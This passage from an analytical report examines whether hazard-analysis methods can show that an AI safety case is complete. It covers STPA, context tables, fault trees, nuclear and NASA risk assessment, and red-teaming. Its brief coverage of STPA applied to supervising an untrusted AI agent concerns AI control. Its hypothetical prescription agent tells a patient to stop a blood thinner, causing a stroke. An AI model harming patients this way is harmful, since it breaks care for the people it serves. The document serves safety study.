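| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent approves before the latest blood test result arrives |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | A twelve-month approval continues after the patient should have stopped the drug |

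At this stage the team ignores the interaction checker and the physician, because it wants to identify the dangerous commands before considering what would stop them. In the fourth step, the team might find that the agent approves the drug because the record lacks last month's diagnosis of kidney disease. It would also consider why a correct refusal might have no effect, for example because the pharmacy fills an older repeat order.

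An auditor can easily check the third step by counting the arrows in the diagram and looking for four answers for each. The fourth step is harder to audit. Koivisto found that the number of loss scenarios depends heavily on how readily the analyst combines similar causes, and that STPA offers no way to rank the scenarios. An STPA team has to think of the causes itself, as a HAZOP team does when it fills in the causes column.

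### Thomas's context tables

The four questions also leave the team to think of the circumstances. A command to open a train's doors is safe at a platform and dangerous between stations. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, therefore made the circumstances part of the definition. John Thomas, then working with Leveson at MIT, writes an unsafe control action as (S, T, CA, C):

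- S is the controller, such as the program that operates the train's doors.
- T is whether the controller gives the command or doesn't give it.
- CA is the command, such as "open the doors".
- C is the context, such as "the train is moving".

A context consists of one value for each of several variables, and Thomas takes the variables from the wording of the hazards. One hazard is that the doors open when the train is moving or isn't at a platform, so the train's motion and position are variables. Another is that people can't get out in an emergency, so whether there is an emergency is also a variable. Thomas adds columns for whether giving the command too early or too late would be hazardous in each context. He treats stopping a command as a separate command, such as "stop opening the doors".

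A computer can now generate every combination of controller, command, and context, with the command either given or not given. Engineers then delete the combinations that cause no hazard. Thomas calls this "essentially a trimming exercise", because the generated list already contains every unsafe control action.

The same table can produce requirements for the software. For a given command, let HP(C) mean that giving it in context C causes a hazard, let HNP(C) mean that not giving it causes a hazard, and let R(C) mean that the software must give it. Then:

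- HP(C) ⇒ not R(C)
- HNP(C) ⇒ R(C)

If HP(C) and HNP(C) are both true, no software can satisfy both rules, and a program can flag the conflict for the engineers. Thomas's example is a fire on a moving train, where opening the doors risks a fall and keeping them shut traps the passengers with the fire. The designers could resolve the conflict by giving passengers a way into the next car.

Trimming still depends on human judgement, and Thomas's example seems to contain a mistake. When there is no emergency, one table marks keeping the doors shut as harmless if the train has stopped away from a platform, whether or not somebody is in the doorway. But as Thomas describes the software requirements, the doors must open whenever they are closing on a person and the train has stopped. The table and the requirements contradict each other when a person is caught in the doors just short of a platform.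 Opening the doors there is also a hazard on Thomas's list, so the rules should flag a conflict, but they can't once an engineer has marked keeping the doors shut as safe.

### The missing variable

Suppose a patient asks the prescription agent to renew methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The developer chooses three yes/no variables: whether the patient still needs the drug, has kidney disease, or takes trimethoprim, an antibiotic that makes methotrexate more toxic. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The agent has three actions, and it can take or not take each of them, so the full table has 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 rows. The 16 rows about approval fit into five lines:

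| Still needs the drug | Kidney disease | Takes trimethoprim | Hazardous to approve? | Hazardous not to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Either | Either | Yes | No |

Three lines of the table have "yes" in both of the last columns, so a patient with kidney disease who needs treatment is at risk whether or not the agent approves the request. The developer can resolve this conflict by making the agent pass these requests to a physician, who can prescribe something else.

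However, methotrexate can also cause miscarriage and birth defects. Adding pregnancy as a fourth variable would double the table to 96 rows, but the 48-row table has no blank cell or other sign that a variable is missing. A pregnant patient with healthy kidneys who takes no trimethoprim belongs in the first line, where the team has judged that approving is safe and not approving is hazardous. Although every step of the derivation is correct, the rule HNP(C) ⇒ R(C) then requires the software to approve a drug that can harm the pregnancy.

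Thomas's claim that nobody needs to add a row is therefore true only relative to the inputs, which are the hazards, controllers, commands, variables and values. The variables come from the hazards, which come from a preliminary analysis. If that analysis describes an unsuitable drug only in terms of kidneys and interactions, pregnancy will be missing from every later table. The table gives close to the best possible support for the coverage premise, because a program can prove that it contains every combination, but it gives no support to the adequacy premise. To find pregnancy, the team would have to look outside the table, for instance at the warnings in the drug's leaflet.

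Teams are also tempted to leave variables out because the tables are so large. Each yes/no variable doubles the number of rows, so ten of them would produce 6,144 rows for methotrexate alone. Thomas (2013), in a doctoral thesis with the same title, develops ways to cope with large tables, such as arranging variables in a hierarchy and writing rules that fill in many rows at once. The developer could also replace all the medical variables with one, "the drug is safe for this patient". That table would be short and omit no patient, but it would help the team no more than HAZOP's "other than", because somebody would still have to work out what makes the drug unsafe.

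### Comparisons with HAZOP and fault trees

Leveson regards a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) as the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It examined the system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant began operating, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP led by facilitators with decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, but none dealt with a missing design requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire at the plant. The design did not require the supply of seal gas to be cut off when the methanator, another reactor in the plant, shut down.

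After the fire, a second team analysed the same system with STPA. This team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Leveson reports that its members knew nothing of the fire and used only information available before the plant started operating. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrections made since.

This is strong evidence that a good STPA can find something a good HAZOP missed, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers tested STPA on a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident, so on that cause STPA could only do as well or better. Leveson gives a long list of things the HAZOP team did not adequately consider, including missing feedback and conflicting commands from two controllers, but doesn't list what the STPA team overlooked. A fairer test would use plants chosen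 before anyone knew what had gone wrong, and would count what each method missed.

An older comparison used a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had drawn for TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) called it the best fault tree for a complex software system that Leveson's group had seen. The paper analysed TCAS II with STPA to see whether the results would include everything in the tree and more.

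Leveson concluded that the STPA included more unsafe commands than the fault tree and explained more fully why somebody might give them. Some branches of the tree ended with a note that the fault depended on human factors. In one such branch, a pilot takes the wrong action because of information on the cockpit display. Leveson would go on to ask what information might be missing or misleading, and why.

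The most striking difference is that the fault tree omits a combination of events from a real collision over Lake Constance. TCAS and a ground controller had given one of the pilots contradictory instructions, and the pilot obeyed the controller. STPA specifically prompts analysts to look for two controllers giving conflicting commands. But Leveson did the analysis after the collision and acknowledges that hindsight may have influenced it. The inventor of a method is also likely to apply it with unusual skill and patience, which may explain the result as much as the method itself does.

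Leveson attributes the difference to STPA's explicit criteria, whereas a fault tree depends on the analyst's imagination. But the MITRE team also began by listing the incorrect commands for each part of the system, as an STPA team would. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking about commands, and that analysts could get some of it without adopting the whole method.

### The student experiment

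*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a study at the University of Stuttgart of 21 students in three groups of seven. The groups looked for software safety requirements in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. Each group used STPA on one system, a fault tree on another, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on the third. In FMEA, analysts ask how each component could fail and what would follow. The students had two hours of training in each technique and two hours for each task.

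| Technique | Mean recall | Mean share of requirement types found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

The differences in recall were statistically significant. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two techniques, but it produced the most requirements per minute.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall by dividing the number of requirements a group reported by the total that all three techniques produced. Nobody had a complete list of the true requirements. If all three groups had overlooked a hazard in the brakes, that would not have lowered any group's recall.

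The unrounded means, 0.443, 0.326 and 0.231, also add up to exactly 1. If two groups had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once, the sum would have been more than 1. Either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a system as simple as train doors, or the total counted duplicates separately. In the second case, the score measures only the relative length of each group's list. That is still useful, because the students using STPA also found more types of requirement, but a recall of 0.44 doesn't mean that STPA finds 44% of all the requirements.

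### The result at Loviisa

Koivisto compared the STPA of the backup cooling system with the plant's existing risk model. An earlier FMEA had identified 40 ways the system's 27 components could fail, and a human reliability analysis had added four operator errors. The STPA identified all 44 and described the operator errors in more detail. The existing model gives a single probability that the operator fails to recognise the need for backup cooling or fails to operate it. With STPA, Koivisto could separate the reasons this might happen.

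Even so, Koivisto judged that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took, and that FMEA is probably more effective at finding failures of single components. Experts in the nuclear industry thought the control diagram was the most useful part, as it gathered information from many documents into one picture. Koivisto recommends STPA as an additional tool but doubts that it can replace other methods.

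This result may differ from the one at the fertilizer plant because the two systems are controlled differently. The cooling system at Loviisa has no automatic control. People open its valves and start its pump by hand, so there is little software that could give a dangerous command. The fertilizer plant had automatic shutdowns that interacted with one another and with human operators. If STPA is mainly good at finding unsafe interactions between controllers, it should add more at the fertilizer plant. Koivisto makes a similar point about the simplicity of the cooling system.

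In the Loviisa result, STPA matched all 44 known items, which is good evidence that switching to it would not lose what the older methods had found. But the match is little evidence of completeness, because the comparison cannot detect a hazard that both analyses missed.

### Whether analysts agree

The evidence that different analysts get similar answers from STPA is less encouraging than its fixed questions would suggest. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read, Hulme and their colleagues compared STPA with three other methods on an imaginary workplace, checking each result against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the best overall score. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA's score may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

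Other researchers have tested whether analysts who repeat an STPA get the same results, and whether those results match a reference analysis. STPA identified more risks than the two other methods tested, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. This matters for a completeness claim because if one analyst produces two different lists for the same system, at least one list omits a real risk or includes a false one, and the analyst can't tell which by rereading the procedure. A safety case that relies on STPA would be stronger if two teams did the analysis separately and the developer reported how much their lists differed.

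Ladkin describes a more direct challenge, in which the computer scientist Daniel Jackson applied formal analysis to an example in one of Leveson's books and found that the hazard analysis was incomplete. Jan Sanders then tried Ladkin's own vocabulary-based method and found features that Jackson's analysis had missed as well. Ladkin doesn't say whether the example used STPA, and is hardly a neutral judge of a comparison that favored Ladkin's method. Still, the account suggests that neither expert authorship nor formal analysis guarantees a full list of hazards.

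Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed STPA or worked closely with them. Teikari (2014) reviewed the method for the Finnish research centre VTT in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* and called experience with it very positive, but wanted more independent experience. The Stuttgart and Loviisa studies have since provided some. There is also no agreed way to compare the results of hazard identification methods. Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues, in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, write that effective measures don't yet readily exist, and propose one based on how people, equipment and procedures interact. In 2004, Leveson described HAZOP's results as a subset of STPA's, but no comparison so far has counted enough hazards found by each method to support that.

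### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that AI developers should try STPA because their published frameworks describe only unstructured ways of finding hazards. Mylius applies STPA to a published plan for supervising an AI agent that its developer does not fully trust. Mylius argues that a systematic search can find causes that an unstructured discussion would miss, and that the links between steps let a reviewer trace each cause back to a loss. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes.

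Mylius also answers several likely objections. STPA takes time and needs people who know it, but a company can begin with the losses it fears most and train its own staff. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The results depend on expert judgement, but Mylius thinks this may be the best available basis when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. These are reasonable answers to whether STPA is worth the effort, but they don't address whether its list would be complete. Mylius recommends a pilot that would compare STPA's findings with those of a company's current methods.

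The most important limit is in the first step, where Mylius assumes that a threat model (an account of how the AI system could cause harm) already exists and takes the hazards from it. If the threat model omits a hazard, the team won't ask which commands could lead to it. Mylius notes that the loss scenarios may suggest additions to the threat model, but this depends on an analyst noticing the omission while looking for something else.

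Mylius also explains how to turn an STPA into a safety case. The developer argues that the system is safe because it prevents every loss, and that it prevents each loss by preventing certain hazards. The argument continues in the same way through the commands, the ways each command could be unsafe, and the loss scenarios. Mylius writes that this pattern can build confidence that the case has missed no cause. But the argument depends on five lists, and by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard each needs its own evidence of completeness. Thomas's tables can supply that evidence only for the list of unsafe control actions, and only if the lists of hazards and commands are already complete.

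One advantage of STPA over HAZOP for a general-purpose model is that the team starts from what must not happen, so it doesn't need a statement of what the model should do in every situation. The team can also decide that approving methotrexate for a pregnant patient is unsafe without knowing what goes on inside the network. Mylius applies STPA to the system around the model, including its users, monitors and human reviewers, and treats the model's inner workings as a separate field of research.

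The fourth step is harder. Engineers can read a conventional program to see which variables led to an unsafe command, but a language model has no list of variables to check. It might approve a renewal because of a phrase in the patient's message that nobody thought relevant. The developer can leave the reason unexplained and add a conventional program that blocks methotrexate whenever the record shows a pregnancy. This protects patients whatever the model's reasons are, but only against unsafe commands already identified, and only if the record is correct.

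Free text also makes the commands hard to list. In the earlier example, a patient stopped taking a blood thinner on the agent's advice and had a stroke. The control diagram might well help the team find this hazard, because drawing an arrow from the agent to the patient forces them to ask how a message could be unsafe. But that one arrow stands for every sentence the agent could write, and a context table can't have a row for each. If the agent can send only the eight approved questions, the team has 11 commands and, with the three original variables, 11 × 8 × 2 = 176 rows for methotrexate, which a few pharmacists could examine in a day or two. If the agent can write anything, the pharmacists could fill in a single row labelled "sends a message", answer that it is sometimes hazardous, and still not consider that the agent might tell a patient to stop taking a blood thinner.

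## Working back from a known harm with fault trees

A HAZOP or an STPA lists things that could go wrong, but doesn't give their probabilities. A fault tree can supply those probabilities. The analyst chooses one harmful event, works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and calculates the event's probability from the probabilities of those causes.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. Electrical and mechanical parts often failed at the time, and Thomas recounts that nobody had a way to analyse every combination of failures that could launch a missile by accident.

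### Gates and minimal cut sets

In a fault tree, the harmful event is called the top event. Gates connect it to its causes, and connect those causes to their own. All the causes under an AND gate must occur to produce the event above it, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough. The tree ends in basic events, such as a stuck valve, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

The Bell Laboratories study used a hot water tank as an example. The tank ruptures if the relief valve fails to open and the burner fails to shut off. The burner stays on if the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails.

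A cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that is no longer enough. The tank has three minimal cut sets, each pairing the relief valve with one of the other three parts. Since the relief valve is in all of them, engineers would probably improve it first.

Teikari gives a larger example, in which two pumps fill a tank and either can do the job alone. Each pump has four basic events that would stop it. With + for OR and × for AND, the tank runs short if

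(A1 + A2 + A3 + A4) × (B1 + B2 + B3 + B4)

Multiplying this out gives 16 pairs, which are the minimal cut sets. If the basic events are independent, the probability of each pair is the product of its two probabilities. The sum over all the cut sets C1 to Cn then gives an upper bound:

P(top event) ≤ P(C1) + P(C2) + … + P(Cn)

The sum can be too high because it double-counts occasions when two cut sets occur together, but the error is small when failures are rare. If each of the eight basic events has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the sum is 16 in a million and the exact answer is 15.95 in a million.

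A computer can do all of this, and an auditor can repeat it with a different program. Given the tree, the list of minimal cut sets is provably complete, which is the strongest support a coverage premise can have. But the upper bound applies only to the causes in the tree. If the tree omits a cause, such as the pumps' shared water source running dry, the true probability may be far above the bound.

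### What the analyst has to supply

Fault tree analysis has no procedure for choosing the top event or the causes to put under each gate. Thomas points out that analysts think of the causes themselves, from experience and a mental picture of the system, and use the tree only to record them.

Thomas found simple omissions in trees from real projects. One tree, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, included the possibility that an air traffic controller mistakes an alert for a false alarm, but not that the controller fails to see the alert. Another included a controller incorrectly checking the difference between two aircraft's speeds, but not forgetting to check it. HAZOP's guide word "no" would have prompted analysts to consider both possibilities. The tree for TCAS II omitted something less obvious, the contradictory instructions behind the Lake Constance collision.

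Fault tree analysis also has no rule for when to stop. An analyst can nearly always break an event down further, and Thomas writes that people often stop where the causes become obscure or complicated, although these may be the most important ones. Analysts commonly represent software as a single box labelled "software failure".

For a language model, one box in the tree may be the best anyone can do, and it isn't necessarily a gap. If a developer measures how often the model proposes a harmful renewal, the result includes every cause that arises in the test requests, whether or not anyone understands it. A cause that never arises in the tests will be missing from both the measurement and the tree.

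### The prescription agent's missing branch

Suppose the developer's top event is that the pharmacy receives an order for a drug that would harm the patient. All the figures here are invented. In tests, the model proposes a harmful renewal once in 1,000 requests (M), and the interaction checker misses one harmful proposal in 100 (C). The tree has one AND gate and one cut set, M × C, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

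Now suppose a hospital has prescribed trimethoprim to a patient who takes methotrexate, but the patient's record doesn't show it yet. The model has no information that would make it refuse the methotrexate, and the checker can't detect the dangerous combination, so one outdated record (R) makes both fail. The tests used correct records, so they couldn't have revealed this. The tree becomes M × C + R. If R happens once in 10,000 requests, the total is 11 in 100,000, eleven times the first answer.

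The developer's arithmetic was right, but the tree was incomplete. R is a common cause, a single event that produces several failures the analyst had treated as independent. Adding a safeguard that relies on the same record makes the omission worse. Suppose the physician misses one in ten of the harmful approvals that get past the checker, but cannot notice an outdated record.

| Safeguards in the tree | Harmful orders per million, without R | With R | Ratio |
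|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 10 | 110 | 11 |
| Checker and physician | 1 | 101 | 101 |

The physician reduces the true risk by about 8%, but the developer who omitted R would report a tenfold reduction. Very small probabilities in a safety case often come from multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards, so a reviewer should ask what those safeguards share.

Even a perfect tree for this top event would omit the patient who had a stroke after stopping a blood thinner, because the order was correct. It would also omit patients who go without a drug they need. Each of these harms needs its own tree, and the method provides no way to tell when there are enough trees.

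### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a calculation of how likely a system's accidents are and how much harm they would do. The analysts first tried to draw one comprehensive fault tree, but it became too large to be practical, so they developed event trees to divide up the work. An event tree starts with a failure such as a burst pipe and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A separate fault tree for each safety system gives the probability that it fails.

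The study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

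One reason was its poor treatment of common causes. When two failures may share a cause, the probability of both can be as high as the smaller of their separate probabilities. For the agent's model and checker, the probability that both fail could be from 1 in 100,000, if they fail independently, to 1 in 1,000, if the checker misses every harmful proposal. WASH-1400 sometimes took the geometric mean of two such limits, which here would be 1 in 10,000. Lewis and colleagues called this method arbitrary.

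Another criticism was that the study had analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the added uncertainty. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that had reduced one of the calculated core-melt probabilities tenfold. An AI developer who reuses one model's fault tree in the safety case for another would be extrapolating in a similar way.

### The Lewis review on completeness

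Lewis and colleagues wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing fault trees and event trees. They argued that analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk.

This requirement is more sensible than perfection but still hard to meet, because it means estimating the size of omissions that nobody has identified. The group counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. It then considered two ways an omission that large could have occurred in the study.

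The analysts might have discarded too many of the accident sequences they identified. This is fairly easy to check by adding up rough estimates for the discarded sequences. The WASH-1400 team said the total was small, and the group had no reason to doubt this but did not verify it independently.

The analysts might also never have thought of an important sequence. Some members concluded from experience that unidentified sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Since the study's publication, nobody had found a new sequence that would double the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also produced no recognised warning of an unlisted major accident, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Frank von Hippel dissented. He doubted that the method could give such confidence about anything as complex as a nuclear power plant.

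Von Hippel's argument was reasonable, because even if core melts had been ten times as likely as the study predicted, there would have been a 78% chance of seeing none in 500 reactor-years. Near misses are more informative because they happen more often, but only if engineers recognise them as near misses.

### Three Mile Island and the later record

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling.

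WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough priority. The general form of the accident was therefore no surprise. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame the core melt mainly on control-room instruments that were inadequate for diagnosing the problem. WASH-1400's fault trees included the failure of emergency cooling water to reach the core, but its estimate of the probability of that failure left out this cause.

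By the end of 2012 there had been three core-melt accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, which is four times the rate WASH-1400 predicted. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk, since risk analyses did not yet cover the kind of operator errors made at Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima alone gives one in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. On this reading, WASH-1400 was roughly right about the rate of accidents from the causes it listed, but underestimated the total because it omitted other causes.

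Three accidents are too few to be sure of this. Still, if the study's rate had been right for every reactor in the world, there would have been only about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The more serious problem is that WASH-1400 studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The nuclear industry also viewed the study more favourably. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that WASH-1400's results were most likely pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than 4.

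### Completeness uncertainty

American nuclear guidance now calls this problem completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which engineers usually call NUREG-1855, defines it as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not account for. The guidance distinguishes this from parameter uncertainty, which concerns numbers such as how often a valve sticks, and from model uncertainty, which arises when experts disagree about how to represent something.

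Analysts know about some omissions. A plant's PRA may not cover earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. It may also leave out ageing or the way the company is run, because nobody agrees on how to model their effects. Analysts can either extend the PRA to cover a known omission or carry out a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the omission is too small to matter. For example, the prescription agent's developer may know that the tree ignores computer failures at the pharmacy. If these affect one request in 10 million, and the developer assumes that every one leads to a harmful order, they add at most 1% to the original 1 in 100,000.

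Nobody can put a bound on a cause that nobody has thought of. The developer could not have bounded the outdated record before somebody thought of it, however good the rest of the analysis was. Drouin and colleagues therefore leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins. A safety case could usefully make the same division, giving a bound for each known omission and a separate argument about the unknown ones.

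### NASA's margin for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out how large a margin should be, mainly from the history of spaceflight. They set out to cover both unknown risks and underappreciated ones, which engineers had identified but thought too small to worry about.

In the two years after the Space Shuttle's first flight in 1981, estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a flight ranged from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 35. NASA's later risk model, which incorporated lessons from the loss of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the risk was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have shown at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times what such an assessment would have shown.

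Both accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. A complete list of hazards would not have closed the gap, so the factor of five is not due only to hazards missing from the list.

The Shuttle's risk could also rise because of changes that weren't meant to affect the Shuttle's safety. NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam after a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. An update to the language model behind the prescription agent could have a similar effect.

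Launch systems in general also fail more often in their early launches. In the 15 systems with at least five launches by 1999, including the Shuttle, 21 of the first 75 launches failed, or 28%, compared with a long-run failure rate of about 7%.

From these records, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin equal to some multiple of the known risk:

- **0** for a system with at least 125 flights whose risk has levelled off.
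- **About 1** for a new system with little new technology, mild time pressure and managers who put safety first.
- **About 4** for new technology or tightly linked parts, under significant time pressure, when managers treat cost or schedule as at least as important as safety.
- **Up to 9** for new technology under extreme time pressure, with safety well down the list of priorities.

With a multiple of 4, the total risk is five times the known risk. If NASA will tolerate a total risk of 1 in 1,000, the known risk calculated in the PRA must be no more than 1 in 5,000.

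By these criteria, many new AI products would need a multiple of at least 4. However, the multiples are meant for a known risk that comes from a full PRA and agrees with long experience of similar systems. The agent's developer has neither a full PRA nor that experience. A multiple of 4 would be better than 0, but the developer couldn't cite the Shuttle as evidence that 4 is enough.

### Adding a branch for all other causes

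Another repair is to put the unknown causes into the tree. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a branch for them under an OR gate. Let PK be the probability of failure from the known causes and PT the probability of failure from any cause. If the known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of the new branch is

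PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK)

For example, Everett and Dezfuli write that the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200. If the fault tree for a new rocket gives 1 in 1,000, and its designers have no reason to expect it to beat the historical rate, PU is about 1 in 250, so unknown causes make up four-fifths of the risk. Managers will make better decisions with 1 in 200 than with 1 in 1,000, and they can lower the figure as successful flights accumulate, but it doesn't tell engineers what to fix.

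The formula needs a value of PT from outside the tree, which the prescription agent's developer could get from a pilot. Suppose doctors compare 50,000 of the agent's orders with each patient's full history, including medicines missing from the record, and find 20 harmful ones. PT is then about 4 in 10,000. The enlarged tree gives 1.1 in 10,000, so unlisted causes account for about 2.9 in 10,000. This number is meaningful because the doctors could find a harmful order whatever its cause. It holds only for similar patients and the same model, and a pilot of this size can't support claims about much rarer harms. Even if the doctors had found no harmful orders, the developer could only have said with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000.

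Without such data, the branch only hides the gap, like a final "other" entry in a list. Any figure for it, such as 1 in a million, would be a guess. Everett and Dezfuli don't see the need for PT as much of an obstacle, because they think someone with no belief about the total risk would have no reason to suspect unknown causes. This seems wrong, because a reviewer may know that earlier analyses of similar systems nearly always missed something, and still have no idea how much risk is missing from this one.

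People also tend to underestimate the probability of causes that a fault tree omits. In the experiments reported in *Fault trees* (1978), some participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and others saw the same tree without several major branches. The second group was "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, describe the same error. When experimenters remove branches, people don't transfer all of the missing probability to the "all other" branch. An expert's estimate for that branch is therefore likely to be too low.

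### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees can be inadequate for general-purpose AI models. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate.

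Assessors who use this framework start from a taxonomy of the system and its surroundings instead of a list of components. It has four top categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances:** the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it can act.
- **Impact domains:** the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could harm.

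Each category has four levels of detail beneath it, ending in individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues derive the categories from first principles, by asking what any system needs to perceive the world and act on it. They argue that the four categories together cover where a hazard starts, how it develops and where the harm occurs. They aim for comprehensive coverage only at the top three of the five levels, because listing every way AI could cause harm is impossible. The lower two levels contain examples, which assessors must supplement for their own system.

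The claim about the top level is believable, since it is hard to think of a harm that involves nothing the system can do, no means of acting and nobody affected. But the categories are so broad that, like HAZOP's "other than", they leave the assessor to do most of the work of finding specific harms. The framework helps by providing prompts. In a bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. An assessor considering the prescription agent's ability to send messages might ask what a very persuasive agent could talk a patient into, and so think of the blood thinner. Assessors using the framework also consider harm from a system that does something well, which an analyst looking only for failures would miss.

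Assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Since the lower levels are a sample, the combined figure covers only the risks that somebody assessed. It can be too low for the same reason as the developer's first tree, and the calculation would not reveal this.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for risks that nobody has foreseen, but AI developers have little basis for choosing its size. Benjamin and colleagues were able to compare what a probabilistic risk assessment would have shown with what happened over more than a hundred Shuttle flights. Doing the same for AI would require quantified risk assessments of earlier models and a record of the harm those models caused. Wisakanto and colleagues say the industry has so far failed to make such assessments.

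## Claiming coverage from red-teaming

The prescription agent's fault tree began with a test result in which the language model proposed a harmful renewal once in 1,000 requests. The developer could get that rate by replaying ordinary requests. In red-teaming, people or programs instead search deliberately for inputs that make an AI model behave harmfully. They may find a hazard that is missing from every grid, table and tree. Developers also present red-teaming as evidence that few failures remain, but how well it supports that claim depends on how much the search covered.

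### Setting up an exercise

Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 products built on generative AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team describes a problem in five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets the techniques work, and the impact. The team starts with the impact and works back to ways of causing it, much as a fault tree analyst starts with the top event.

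For the prescription agent, the impact might be an order for a sedative that the patient should not have, and the actor might be a patient who lies to get it. But the actor need not mean any harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most research assumes a deliberate attacker and overlooks failures that ordinary users trigger by accident. The patient who asked about a blood thinner before a tooth extraction was an ordinary user, and a team told to break through the agent's safeguards might never play that patient.

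Coverage depends partly on who does the testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on well-known models and found three kinds of team: invited experts, members of the public, and other language models. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested.

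The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the testers' instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change which risks an exercise covers. A reader who learns only that a developer "red-teamed the model" therefore knows almost nothing about coverage. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for the developer to answer, such as which version of the model the team tested, what harm it was looking for, what resources it had, and what would have counted as success.

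### Five meanings of coverage

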